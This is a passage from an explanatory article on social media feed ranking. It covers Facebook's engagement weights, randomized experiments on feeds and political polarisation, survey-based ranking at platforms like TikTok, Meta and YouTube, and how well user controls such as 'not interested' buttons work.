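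A Facebook spokesperson replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't contradict the complaint that the algorithm had made political posts nastier since 2018.

### Taking the points away

Facebook reversed parts of the formula slowly. In November 2019 one of its researchers noted that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more common on political misinformation and toxic posts. By January 2020 the company had cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September it cut the reaction to zero, CBS News reported.

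Another part of the formula boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In tests, false posts spread less when Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information, and it made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, whose team worked on the problem, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

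In August 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and more weight to the chance that a user would give negative feedback. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company post that Meta kept updating, reports that people in the tests said in surveys that they saw less content they didn't find valuable. In July 2022, the company applied the lower weights worldwide. Political posts made up only about 3% of what Americans saw on Facebook, so the company could make this change without affecting most of the feed.

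Facebook had also tried heavily demoting posts about politics and other sensitive topics, regardless of the reactions it predicted for them. Social Media Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that views of outlets Facebook considered high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, then fell more than views of outlets users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraisers fell. According to The Washington Times (2023), an internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost". Removing the reward for provoking comments seems to have worked better than demoting all posts on sensitive topics.

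In January 2025 Meta announced a new approach to political posts. Iyer (2025), who had worked at Meta on its algorithms' effects on society, asked in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* whether the company would now bring back the incentives for comments and shares. Meta's current policy, *Our Approach to Political Content*, leaves that question open. Under that policy, Meta treats political posts "more like other types of content" and ranks them using "direct and indirect signals".

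### Does a different feed change people?

Internal memos can show that a formula rewarded angry posts, but they can't show whether those posts made readers angrier. Researchers have tested this by changing people's feeds at random and then measuring affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. They usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

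Academics working with Meta ran three large experiments around the 2020 US election. One was the three-month test in which a chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these people also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge didn't change measurably.

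Another of the experiments removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that the 23,000 users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. That fits what Facebook's data scientists had written about reshares, although the users also saw more uncivil content. The last experiment, described in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by a third. Neither change had a noticeable effect on political attitudes.

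In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues kept X's ranked feed but used a browser extension to move down posts that a language model identified as expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign, in the weeks after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Ten days of the altered feed changed the gap in feeling by about 2 degrees, as much as the long-term trend changes it in more than three years. The usual measures of engagement didn't change significantly.

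### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with nearly 5,000 X users that seemed to shift political opinions. The researchers recruited Americans who were already using either X's ranked feed (76%) or its chronological feed (24%). They paid each person to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. This let them measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

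Turning on the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions. Neither switch had a measurable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

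The ranked feed differed from the chronological one more in who was posting than in its politics. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while those from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, which may explain why turning it off has so little effect.

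Another possible explanation is that people who started on the chronological feed respond to the same posts differently from other users. They had chosen that feed, since X shows the ranked feed by default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't rule out differences in personality. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates for them are also less precise.

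The shift was not necessarily harmful. A conservative might think that the feed corrected a bias in the news, and the researchers detected no increase in hostility. But most people who open an app don't expect it to change their view of a war, and the platform's owner can change the algorithm without telling them. The pattern on X also doesn't hold everywhere. Mosleh and colleagues found that news links drew more engagement when their political leaning matched the platform's, with no consistent advantage for conservative or liberal news.

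### Feeds that researchers built

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. William Brady and colleagues ran it on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, so they could write all three algorithms. X and Facebook can change their algorithms during an experiment without the researchers knowing.

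One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of politically extreme users and of people who post constantly, who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

Moral outrage and political content increased the most in the engagement feed, up about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it compared with the chronological feed. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives an increase of 57.3% after the election. People with the engagement feed also overestimated how much their network disliked the other political side. They misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts as well, but Northwestern's two accounts of the study disagree on whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

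This is the clearest evidence that ranking by engagement amplifies political anger, because the researchers controlled everything about the feeds. The evidence comes from an algorithm that imitates those of the large platforms, on a site whose users lean left. The engagement feed changed how participants saw other people, but it didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

The largest of these tests is also the longest. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months, starting in September 2024. They assigned 9,386 people at random either to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

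| Alternative | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
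| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

Diverse Approval is an example of bridging-based ranking, which favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The researchers chose the last three alternatives through a competition.

Across all five versions, the gap in feeling fell by 1.5 degrees, about as much as the long-term trend changes it in two and a half years. Add News and the version that moved toxic posts down had the clearest effects, and the other three had effects in the same direction. The gap narrowed because people felt both warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change measurably.

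Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly: polarisation, time spent and users' reported experiences. If the new rankings had no effect, one test in twenty would still look significant by chance, so ten tests would produce 0.5 false positives on average, well below the three significant results. The evidence is weaker for polarisation, which passed the usual 5% test, while the effects on users' experiences and time spent on X passed a stricter 1% test. Many participants had dropped out by the last survey, which got 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

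### Why the results differ

Four of these experiments measured affective polarisation in roughly the same way.

| Experiment | Platform | What changed | Length | Effect on the gap in feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | None measurable |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological, or the reverse | 7 weeks | None measurable |
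| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile political posts reranked | 10 days | 2.1 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees |

The experiments probably got different results because they used different comparison feeds. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the shortest and longest experiments are the ones that found an effect. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's bias towards provocative posts, but also removes any filtering of junk. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Moving hostile posts down the feed doesn't have this side effect. So even if an experiment finds that switching to a chronological feed doesn't reduce polarisation, a better algorithm still might.

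The ranked feed in the 2020 experiment was also unusual because, a few days after the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Roose and colleagues reported that mainstream outlets such as CNN then became much more visible, and highly partisan pages less so. The comparison group therefore saw higher-quality news than usual for part of the experiment. This would make the chronological feed look worse, particularly in how much untrustworthy news it showed.

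Industry experience suggests that people take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so an effect measured after ten days might later fade or grow. The 1.5-degree effect is more likely to last as long as the new ranking does. One-off interventions, such as showing people a video, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, but researchers doubt that those effects last.

Browser extensions also work only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If a participant does a quarter of their scrolling on a computer, and the effect grows in proportion to the number of altered posts, changing the phone feed as well would reduce the gap by 6 degrees instead of 1.5. Nobody has tested whether the effect is proportional, and friendly posts seen later in the day may have less effect than the first ones.

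### What the posters learn

All these experiments change what a few thousand people see, but everyone who writes posts still writes for the platform's normal algorithm, and a larger sample can't fix that. The Polish party that made 80% of its posts negative wouldn't have posted more positively just because some of its readers had installed a browser extension.

People who post learn from ranking which posts will spread, and over time this changes the supply of posts for everyone. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have neglected this effect. It could be a serious problem even if a ranked feed barely changes any one reader's opinions in an experiment.

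An experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds might miss much of the effect of ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of political posts are hostile and that ranking raises their share of a feed by half, to 15%. Politicians notice and write more of them, until 16% of all political posts are hostile. A chronological feed now contains 16% hostile posts and a ranked feed contains 24%, so the experiment would put the effect of ranking at 8 percentage points. But a chronological feed would have contained only 10% before anyone adapted to the ranking, so the full effect is 14 points. The experiment misses 6 of those points because its comparison group also sees the extra hostile posts.

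Some evidence suggests that people learn from feeds in this way. In four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that ranking by engagement led people to overestimate how often others post moral and emotional political content that favours their own side. This overestimation was linked to stronger intentions to post such content. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that likes train users to share whatever grabs attention, whether or not it is accurate. In the experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube, participants' own posts became less toxic.

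On Bluesky, by contrast, participants with the engagement feed didn't change what they posted. One reason may be that a random sample of 2,000 users would include few of the people who post or react to the most extreme content. According to Kellogg Insight, small groups produce most of that content and most of the reactions to it, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts at all. The sample also probably included no party's social media team, and professionals who check their numbers every morning have much more reason to adapt than someone who posts twice a month.

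To measure how ranking affects the supply of content, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language community and compare it with similar ones. Facebook's 2018 ranking change came close, but it applied everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them than they did in the experiment, partly because creators would start writing for the new algorithm. That is plausible, though creators might also learn to fake whatever the new algorithm rewards.

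### When the public, the platform and the user disagree

Critics often describe a conflict between what is good for society and what keeps people in the app. Facebook faced this conflict when it trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. The company approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first but didn't reduce visits.

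Some Facebook employees wanted to keep the emergency ranking that had favoured mainstream news after the election. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make it permanent. A spokesperson said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

What users like can differ from both what benefits the public and what keeps people engaged. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. The average participant on X also became a little less hostile. Overall, though, people who saw the alternative rankings reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations across four questions.

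Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and also the largest decline in users' reported experiences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about the other side may be "a downer". Another possible explanation is that the researchers hadn't tried out their rankings on users first. Challenging Stereotypes made experiences worse by nearly as much, and it replaced posts that people may have valued. The version that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation almost as much as Add News, with no significant decline in reported experiences, so whether reducing polarisation makes users' experiences worse probably depends on the method.

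Ranking posts by what users say they want wouldn't necessarily serve the public either. The Twitter feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' answers contained less anger, but also fewer posts from the other political side.

The three aims don't always conflict. After the election, Bluesky users with the "diversified extremity" feed saw fewer toxic posts than those with the engagement feed and said they enjoyed the platform more. The extra time users spent on X also suggests that its algorithm wasn't the best one even for the company. If a few outside researchers can reduce hostility and increase use at the same time, a platform can't defend its current ranking by saying that every improvement would drive users away. The results on Facebook, where users spent less time, give that defence more support.

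Somebody also has to decide what counts as good for society. Researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation weakens support for democracy or leads to violence, so reducing it may do less good than hoped. Even two goals that sound compatible may call for different rankings. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which a bridging algorithm brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, while a different algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate.

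Such decisions are also political inside a company. Facebook built a tool to demote posts that attract many hateful comments, but used it only in groups, not on publishers' pages. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had worried about its effect on right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, arguing that the tool would punish publishers for what their followers wrote and that opponents could get a page's posts demoted by flooding them with abusive comments.

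## Can a platform rank by what users say they value?

A platform can ask its users which posts are worth seeing instead of deciding for them. It can't ask about every post, so it asks a few people, predicts what everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at a workshop were already using surveys about individual items.

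### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform starts by showing a one-question survey to a small share of viewers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets people choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question is at the bottom of the screen, so people can answer with one tap while the video plays. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Kuaishou therefore gets few answers from people who swiped away at once, who are probably the least satisfied.

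The platform then trains a model on the answers, much as it trains a model to predict likes. Finally, it adds the predicted answers to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula that TikTok uses:

final score = Σ weight(answer) × P(answer) + other scores

P(answer) is the predicted chance that the viewer would choose a particular survey answer, such as "I don't like it". The other scores cover actions such as likes and follows. Suppose one video's other scores total 1.00 and its chance of "I don't like it" is 0.20, while a second video's other scores total 0.80 and its chance is 0.05. Without the survey, the first video ranks higher. If the platform gives "I don't like it" a weight of −2, the first video drops to 0.60 and the second to 0.70, so the second ranks higher.

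People who answer surveys aren't typical viewers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) found in a large Google dataset that people were more likely to answer when they were satisfied. For example, a platform might survey 1,000 regular viewers, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% answer, and 1,000 occasional viewers, of whom 40% are satisfied and 2% answer. It would get 120 answers, 88 of them favourable, and conclude that 73% of viewers are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%.

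To correct this, the platform can predict how likely each person is to answer and divide each answer by that probability. Each regular's answer then counts for 10 people and each occasional viewer's for 50, which brings the estimate back to 60%. Traverse and colleagues found in live tests that ranking with corrected predictions led to higher satisfaction, and TikTok uses the same method. But the correction works only if the occasional viewers who answer resemble those who don't. It also makes the estimate less stable, because half of it now depends on the answers of 20 people.

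### How good are the predictions?

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, though some models do better. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the video with the higher prediction in a pair would get the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

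TikTok's model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "I don't like it" than to a randomly chosen other answer about 77% of the time. If one answer in twenty is "I don't like it", that also amounts to a correlation of roughly 0.2.

Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because a feed shows only the top of a very long list. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with users' answers, the 1% of videos with the highest predictions would get answers about half a standard deviation better than average. The gain for any one user may be smaller, because part of the correlation can come from predicting which users give everything high marks, and that doesn't help a platform decide which video to show them first.

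Some of the other 96% is noise that no model could predict, because people don't always rate the same item the same way twice. Some of it reflects gaps in the data. Staff at several platforms said the same model worked better for some subjects than others (cats and politics, for instance), so a platform may need to collect more answers where its predictions are poor.

Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a tap, so it collects less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the clicks and viewing times would swamp the answers, so Li and colleagues gave the survey its own section of the model, which behavioural data can't overwrite. They then trained the main ranking to prefer whichever of two videos had the better answer.

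Li and colleagues tested this for seven days in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% and the company's seven-day retention measure by about 0.04%. They interpret the extra viewing as "sustained user value", but a one-week test can't establish that. The improvement in survey answers is also less impressive because the model had trained on answers to the same question.

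Some researchers avoid that problem by using surveys only as a check. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), for example, describes a ranking method based on several behavioural predictions and uses questionnaire answers to test whether the resulting order matches what satisfied people.

### Asking people whether they will come back

A company has more reason to rank by survey answers if doing so brings people back. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta's researchers have since tried to provide such evidence by asking people about coming back.

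*Retentive Relevance* showed people a video from their own feed and asked how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Meta ran two other surveys under the same conditions, asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time and how well it matched their interests.

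The answers overlapped little with engagement. The researchers measured the overlap using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are unrelated. It was below 0.15 between the answers and every engagement signal they checked. This suggests that people's answers contain information that likes and comments don't, although some of the difference will be noise.

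The researchers next tried to predict who would come back the following day and watch more than a minimal amount. Their basic model used 28 days of past behaviour, the person's activity that day, how they interacted with the video, and some background details. They then added one survey answer at a time.

| Data used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
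|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The answer about returning cut the number of wrong predictions from 22 in 100 to 17. The other two answers made no significant difference.

Five percentage points is a lot for one tap, but it may reflect the viewer more than the video. For example, someone about to go on holiday knows she won't open the app tomorrow, but her history wouldn't show it. To rank videos, a platform needs to know which ones would make the same person more likely to return, and comparing different people can't establish that.

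The live system also has to work without most people's answers, so Meta trained a simple model to predict them. The model uses largely Meta's existing engagement predictions, along with details of the video and the user's past behaviour. Answers that are less related to behaviour can add more to the ranking, but they are harder for such a model to predict.

### A small boost and a sliding penalty

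Meta tested the predictions by adjusting the scores at the end of its ranking process. If p is the predicted chance that a user would say they were likely to return, the rule is:

- p above 0.76: new score = old score + α
- p from 0.38 to 0.76: no change
- p below 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

The boost is the same for every video that qualifies, but the penalty grows as p falls. Meta sets α and β, which control the size of these adjustments, and hasn't published their values. If α were 0.05 and β were 0.5, videos with a p of 0.80 and 0.95 would both gain 0.05. A video with a p of 0.28 would lose 0.05, and one with a p of 0.08 would lose 0.15.

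The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the boosted videos would deserve the boost, and the lower one so that about 60% of the demoted videos would deserve the demotion. Leaving videos between the thresholds alone keeps the model from reordering videos for which its predictions are unreliable.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or three extra sessions for every 10,000. The margin of error was almost as large as the effect, so the true figure could be as low as 0.004%. Complaints changed much more. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, while the rate of likes rose by 0.17%. (The paper describes these changes as percentage points in some places and percentages in others. Sessions per user is a count, so percentages make more sense.)

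The test is good evidence that Meta could remove some unwanted videos without driving people away, but weak evidence that doing so increases retention. The researchers say it doesn't establish longer-term value to users.

### What the return question leaves out

The cyclist with a repair class to teach may find a puncture video extremely useful but not want another once the class is over. If Meta asked her, she would say that the video was worth her time and that she was unlikely to return for more. A man who can't resist celebrity gossip might say that he is very likely to return for more of it, even though he wishes he would stop.

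Both answers are honest, but ranking by them would demote the repair video and boost the gossip. Asking users about returning captures the part of their judgement that also serves the platform. It misses value that doesn't lead to another visit and counts habits that people dislike in themselves.

"Was this video worth your time?" comes much closer to user-defined relevance, but the answers didn't improve the prediction of next-day visits. A company that chose its survey question by how well the answers predicted retention would drop this one, even though ranking by the answers might still keep users. Answers to the interest question didn't improve the prediction either, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest raised engagement and retention on Facebook Reels, though it gives no figure for retention. A whole feed of videos that suit someone's interests might affect whether they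 open the app the next day, even if one such video has no visible effect.

TikTok's experience is consistent with this. Yu and colleagues write that the share of people who say they like a video correlates strongly with the number of daily users. When they improved their survey model, long-term retention rose by 0.01%. The gain is tiny, but the test ran longer than Meta's or Kuaishou's.

### Stars at YouTube

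YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and then asks for the reason, such as whether the video was inspirational. It counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five stars. YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict everyone else's, and holds some of the collected ratings out of training to check the predictions.

Suppose people watch each of two videos for ten minutes on average, and 90% of viewers would give the first at least four stars, compared with 40% for the second. Multiplying watch time by these percentages gives nine minutes of valued watch time per viewer for the first video and four for the second. But if the second video were three times as long and people watched it for thirty minutes on average, its valued watch time would rise to twelve minutes. Counting only valued minutes therefore reduces the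 advantage of long, mediocre videos but doesn't remove it.

YouTube also uses ratings to interpret behaviour. If someone shares every video they watch, including ones they would give a single star, the system gives their shares little weight. This is a sensible way to use scarce ratings, since a few of them can change how the system interprets many clicks.

According to Arab News, two of YouTube's recommendation specialists wanted to spare people the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. The company still lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its two goals. The Mozilla Foundation argues that the evidence suggests YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of well-being. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because YouTube doesn't publish how much weight it gives predicted ratings compared with predicted clicks and viewing.

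### Dislikes at Facebook

Facebook has surveyed its users about individual posts for at least a decade. Zhang and Chen (2016) explained in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the company was asking over a thousand people a day to rate their experience, and surveying tens of thousands more about how much they had wanted to see each story. In 2019 it began asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" Gupta (2021) announced in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that the company would expand its use of direct feedback.

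In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the question isn't about accuracy.

The company also found an easier way to collect users' judgements, through the small X in the corner of each post, which removes the post from the feed. People give this sort of negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as they give positive reactions, but Facebook still trained a model to predict it. Cunningham and colleagues report, from leaked documents, that adding the model to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%, raised ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%, and made "viral inflammatory content" 8% to 10% less common.

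These results are more convincing than Kuaishou's because Facebook trained the model on one kind of judgement and the improvement appeared in another. Organised groups can use a dislike button against people they oppose, which they can't do with a random survey, so some platforms limit how much such feedback can count.

### Quality scores and slow returns

A quality metric gives an item the same score for every user. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Such scores can conflict with users' own judgements. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow wrote that a viewer may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that the company still doesn't want to recommend it. YouTube instead trains a model on human evaluators' assessments. After it began demoting "borderline" videos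 in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

Most platforms at the workshop gave quality metrics substantial weight, and participants generally thought that many of these metrics increase long-term retention. The best-documented examples are YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's long experiment with fewer quality terms, where the benefit took months or even years to appear. In Facebook's case, the terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements.

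YouTube's own account of demoting tabloid content mentions only the eventual 0.5% rise in watch time over two and a half months. Elsewhere, Goodrow described an early dip in viewing, which is at least as important for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

The delay probably occurs because people take time to learn what a feed is like. Someone who taps on three misleading headlines in an evening adds three clicks to the day's total, but may open the app less often a month later. This explanation fits clickbait well because readers can tell that it disappointed them. It fits a false but satisfying video about vaccines much less well, so demoting some kinds of low-quality content may not win back the engagement lost at first.

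### Where users and platforms part

Platforms and users both want to avoid items that disappoint people enough to put them off the app, such as clickbait or videos that don't match someone's interests. Removing these items benefits both and has little downside.

The interests of platforms and users conflict over items that people regret but keep coming back for. Bill Ready, the head of Pinterest, compares these items to a car crash that people can't look away from. In a report by Social Media Today, he says that if you asked them whether they would like to see another one, the vast majority would say no. Pinterest can give up those views and hope for better retention later. But if such items really do bring people back every day, the loss will persist, and the company has to decide whether to accept it.

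Platform relevance and user-defined relevance also conflict over how long people stay, because someone can rate every video highly and still regret spending the evening watching them. A platform could ask users about whole sessions instead. Two platforms at the workshop survey users about their satisfaction with the product, but most ranking changes are too small to have a detectable effect on the answers.

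The conflict is sharpest for a service that its users hope to stop needing. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes how the dating app Hinge asks people how their in-person dates went. A good answer may mean that Hinge will soon lose two customers. The company can accept this partly because some users pay for the service and because it advertises itself as an app "designed to be deleted". A company that earns its money from daily viewing would find that loss harder to accept.

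### Why surveys get so little weight

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many platforms use surveys to track users' general mood rather than to rank posts. Surveys take effort to design, the answers are noisy, and frequent questions annoy people. Even where predicted survey answers affect the ranking, they tend to have little weight. On Facebook, reels with high predicted interest get what Meta calls a "modest boost".

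Part of the reason is that a well-trained model that can't predict an answer accurately keeps its estimates close to the average. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, they vary only a fifth as much as the answers do, so they barely change the order of a feed unless the platform gives them a large weight. A larger weight also makes the mistakes larger. If two in five demotions are wrong, multiplying the penalty by five penalizes those videos five times as heavily.

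Many teams' engagement targets matter at least as much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms don't run holdout experiments for longer than a quarter. A team whose targets fall due in three months has little reason to propose a change that takes two years to show a benefit. In an interview in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, said that it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse figures now for an uncertain benefit.

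The published gains give executives little reason to overrule such a team. Retention rose by hundredths of a percentage point or less in the tests at Kuaishou and TikTok, and sessions rose by a similar proportion at Meta. But all three companies were making small adjustments to feeds they had already tuned for engagement. Their results don't show whether retention would rise or fall if users' answers had the largest weight in the formula.

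## Can users decide for themselves what is relevant?

A platform that ranks by survey answers still writes the questions, predicts most of the answers and decides how much they count. Users can make some of these decisions themselves through user controls, which are settings or buttons that change what a feed ranks or shows. Some controls let them decide much more than others.

| Control | What the user decides | What the platform still decides |
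|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | That one item was unwelcome | Which other items are similar, and how far to demote them |
| Topic list | Which subjects to see more or less of | Which subject an item belongs to, and how to order the items |
| Written request | Anything the user can put into words | What the request means and how much weight it gets |
| Feed run by someone else | Which ranking system to use | Which feed opens first, and which posts break the rules |

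### Do the "not interested" buttons work?

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons keep unwanted videos out of recommendations. About 22,700 volunteers used a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing at all, depending on the volunteer's group. The group that sent nothing served as a control, because a subject can fade from someone's recommendations without any feedback.

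Mozilla found that "don't recommend channel" worked best, cutting similar unwanted recommendations by 43% compared with sending no feedback. Removing a video from the watch history cut them by 29%, "dislike" by 12% and "not interested" by 11%. Mozilla used "Nothing changed" as the title of its chapter on what users reported.

YouTube replied that it doesn't intend the buttons to block whole topics, because that could trap viewers in echo chambers. Someone who rejects one video about cryptocurrency may indeed only dislike the presenter. But the button doesn't let viewers say whether they object to the topic or the presenter, so YouTube has to guess, and in 2022 it seems to have interpreted rejections narrowly.

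More recently, in its disputed case against TikTok, the European Commission preliminarily found that the app's "not interested" option stops working after a while.

In X's published formula, the "not interested" button has a large weight but can still have little effect. The weight of −55.72 applies to the predicted chance that a user will press the button, so within the formula an actual press affects later posts only by changing the predictions. If one press raised the predicted chance for similar posts from 0.001 to 0.005, each of them would lose about 0.22 points, roughly what a 31% chance of a like adds. If the press barely changed the predictions, the feed would stay much the same, and the user could not tell why.

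These presses are valuable to platforms even when they do little for the person pressing. Cunningham and colleagues report that negative feedback can be as useful as likes and comments for predicting a post's quality or what users would say about it in a survey. Facebook found that it could identify accounts with low-quality posts by looking for negative reactions from a varied group of users. One person's press may therefore change other people's feeds. To limit organised misuse, platforms have explored giving each user a trust score.

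### Most people leave the settings alone

At most of the platforms in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, no more than a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Internal Meta documents from the same year reported that young users rarely change their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings.

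Surveys can give a very different impression. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports the consultancy MTM's finding that 94% of regular social media users have taken action to manage what their feeds show them. Both this figure and the platforms' figure could be right, because the platforms' figure leaves out following and unfollowing, while someone who unfollowed one account three years ago could truthfully say they had taken action.

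Another Meta document, which came out in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows how much default settings matter. When Meta showed like counts by default, 0.72% of people chose to hide them, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

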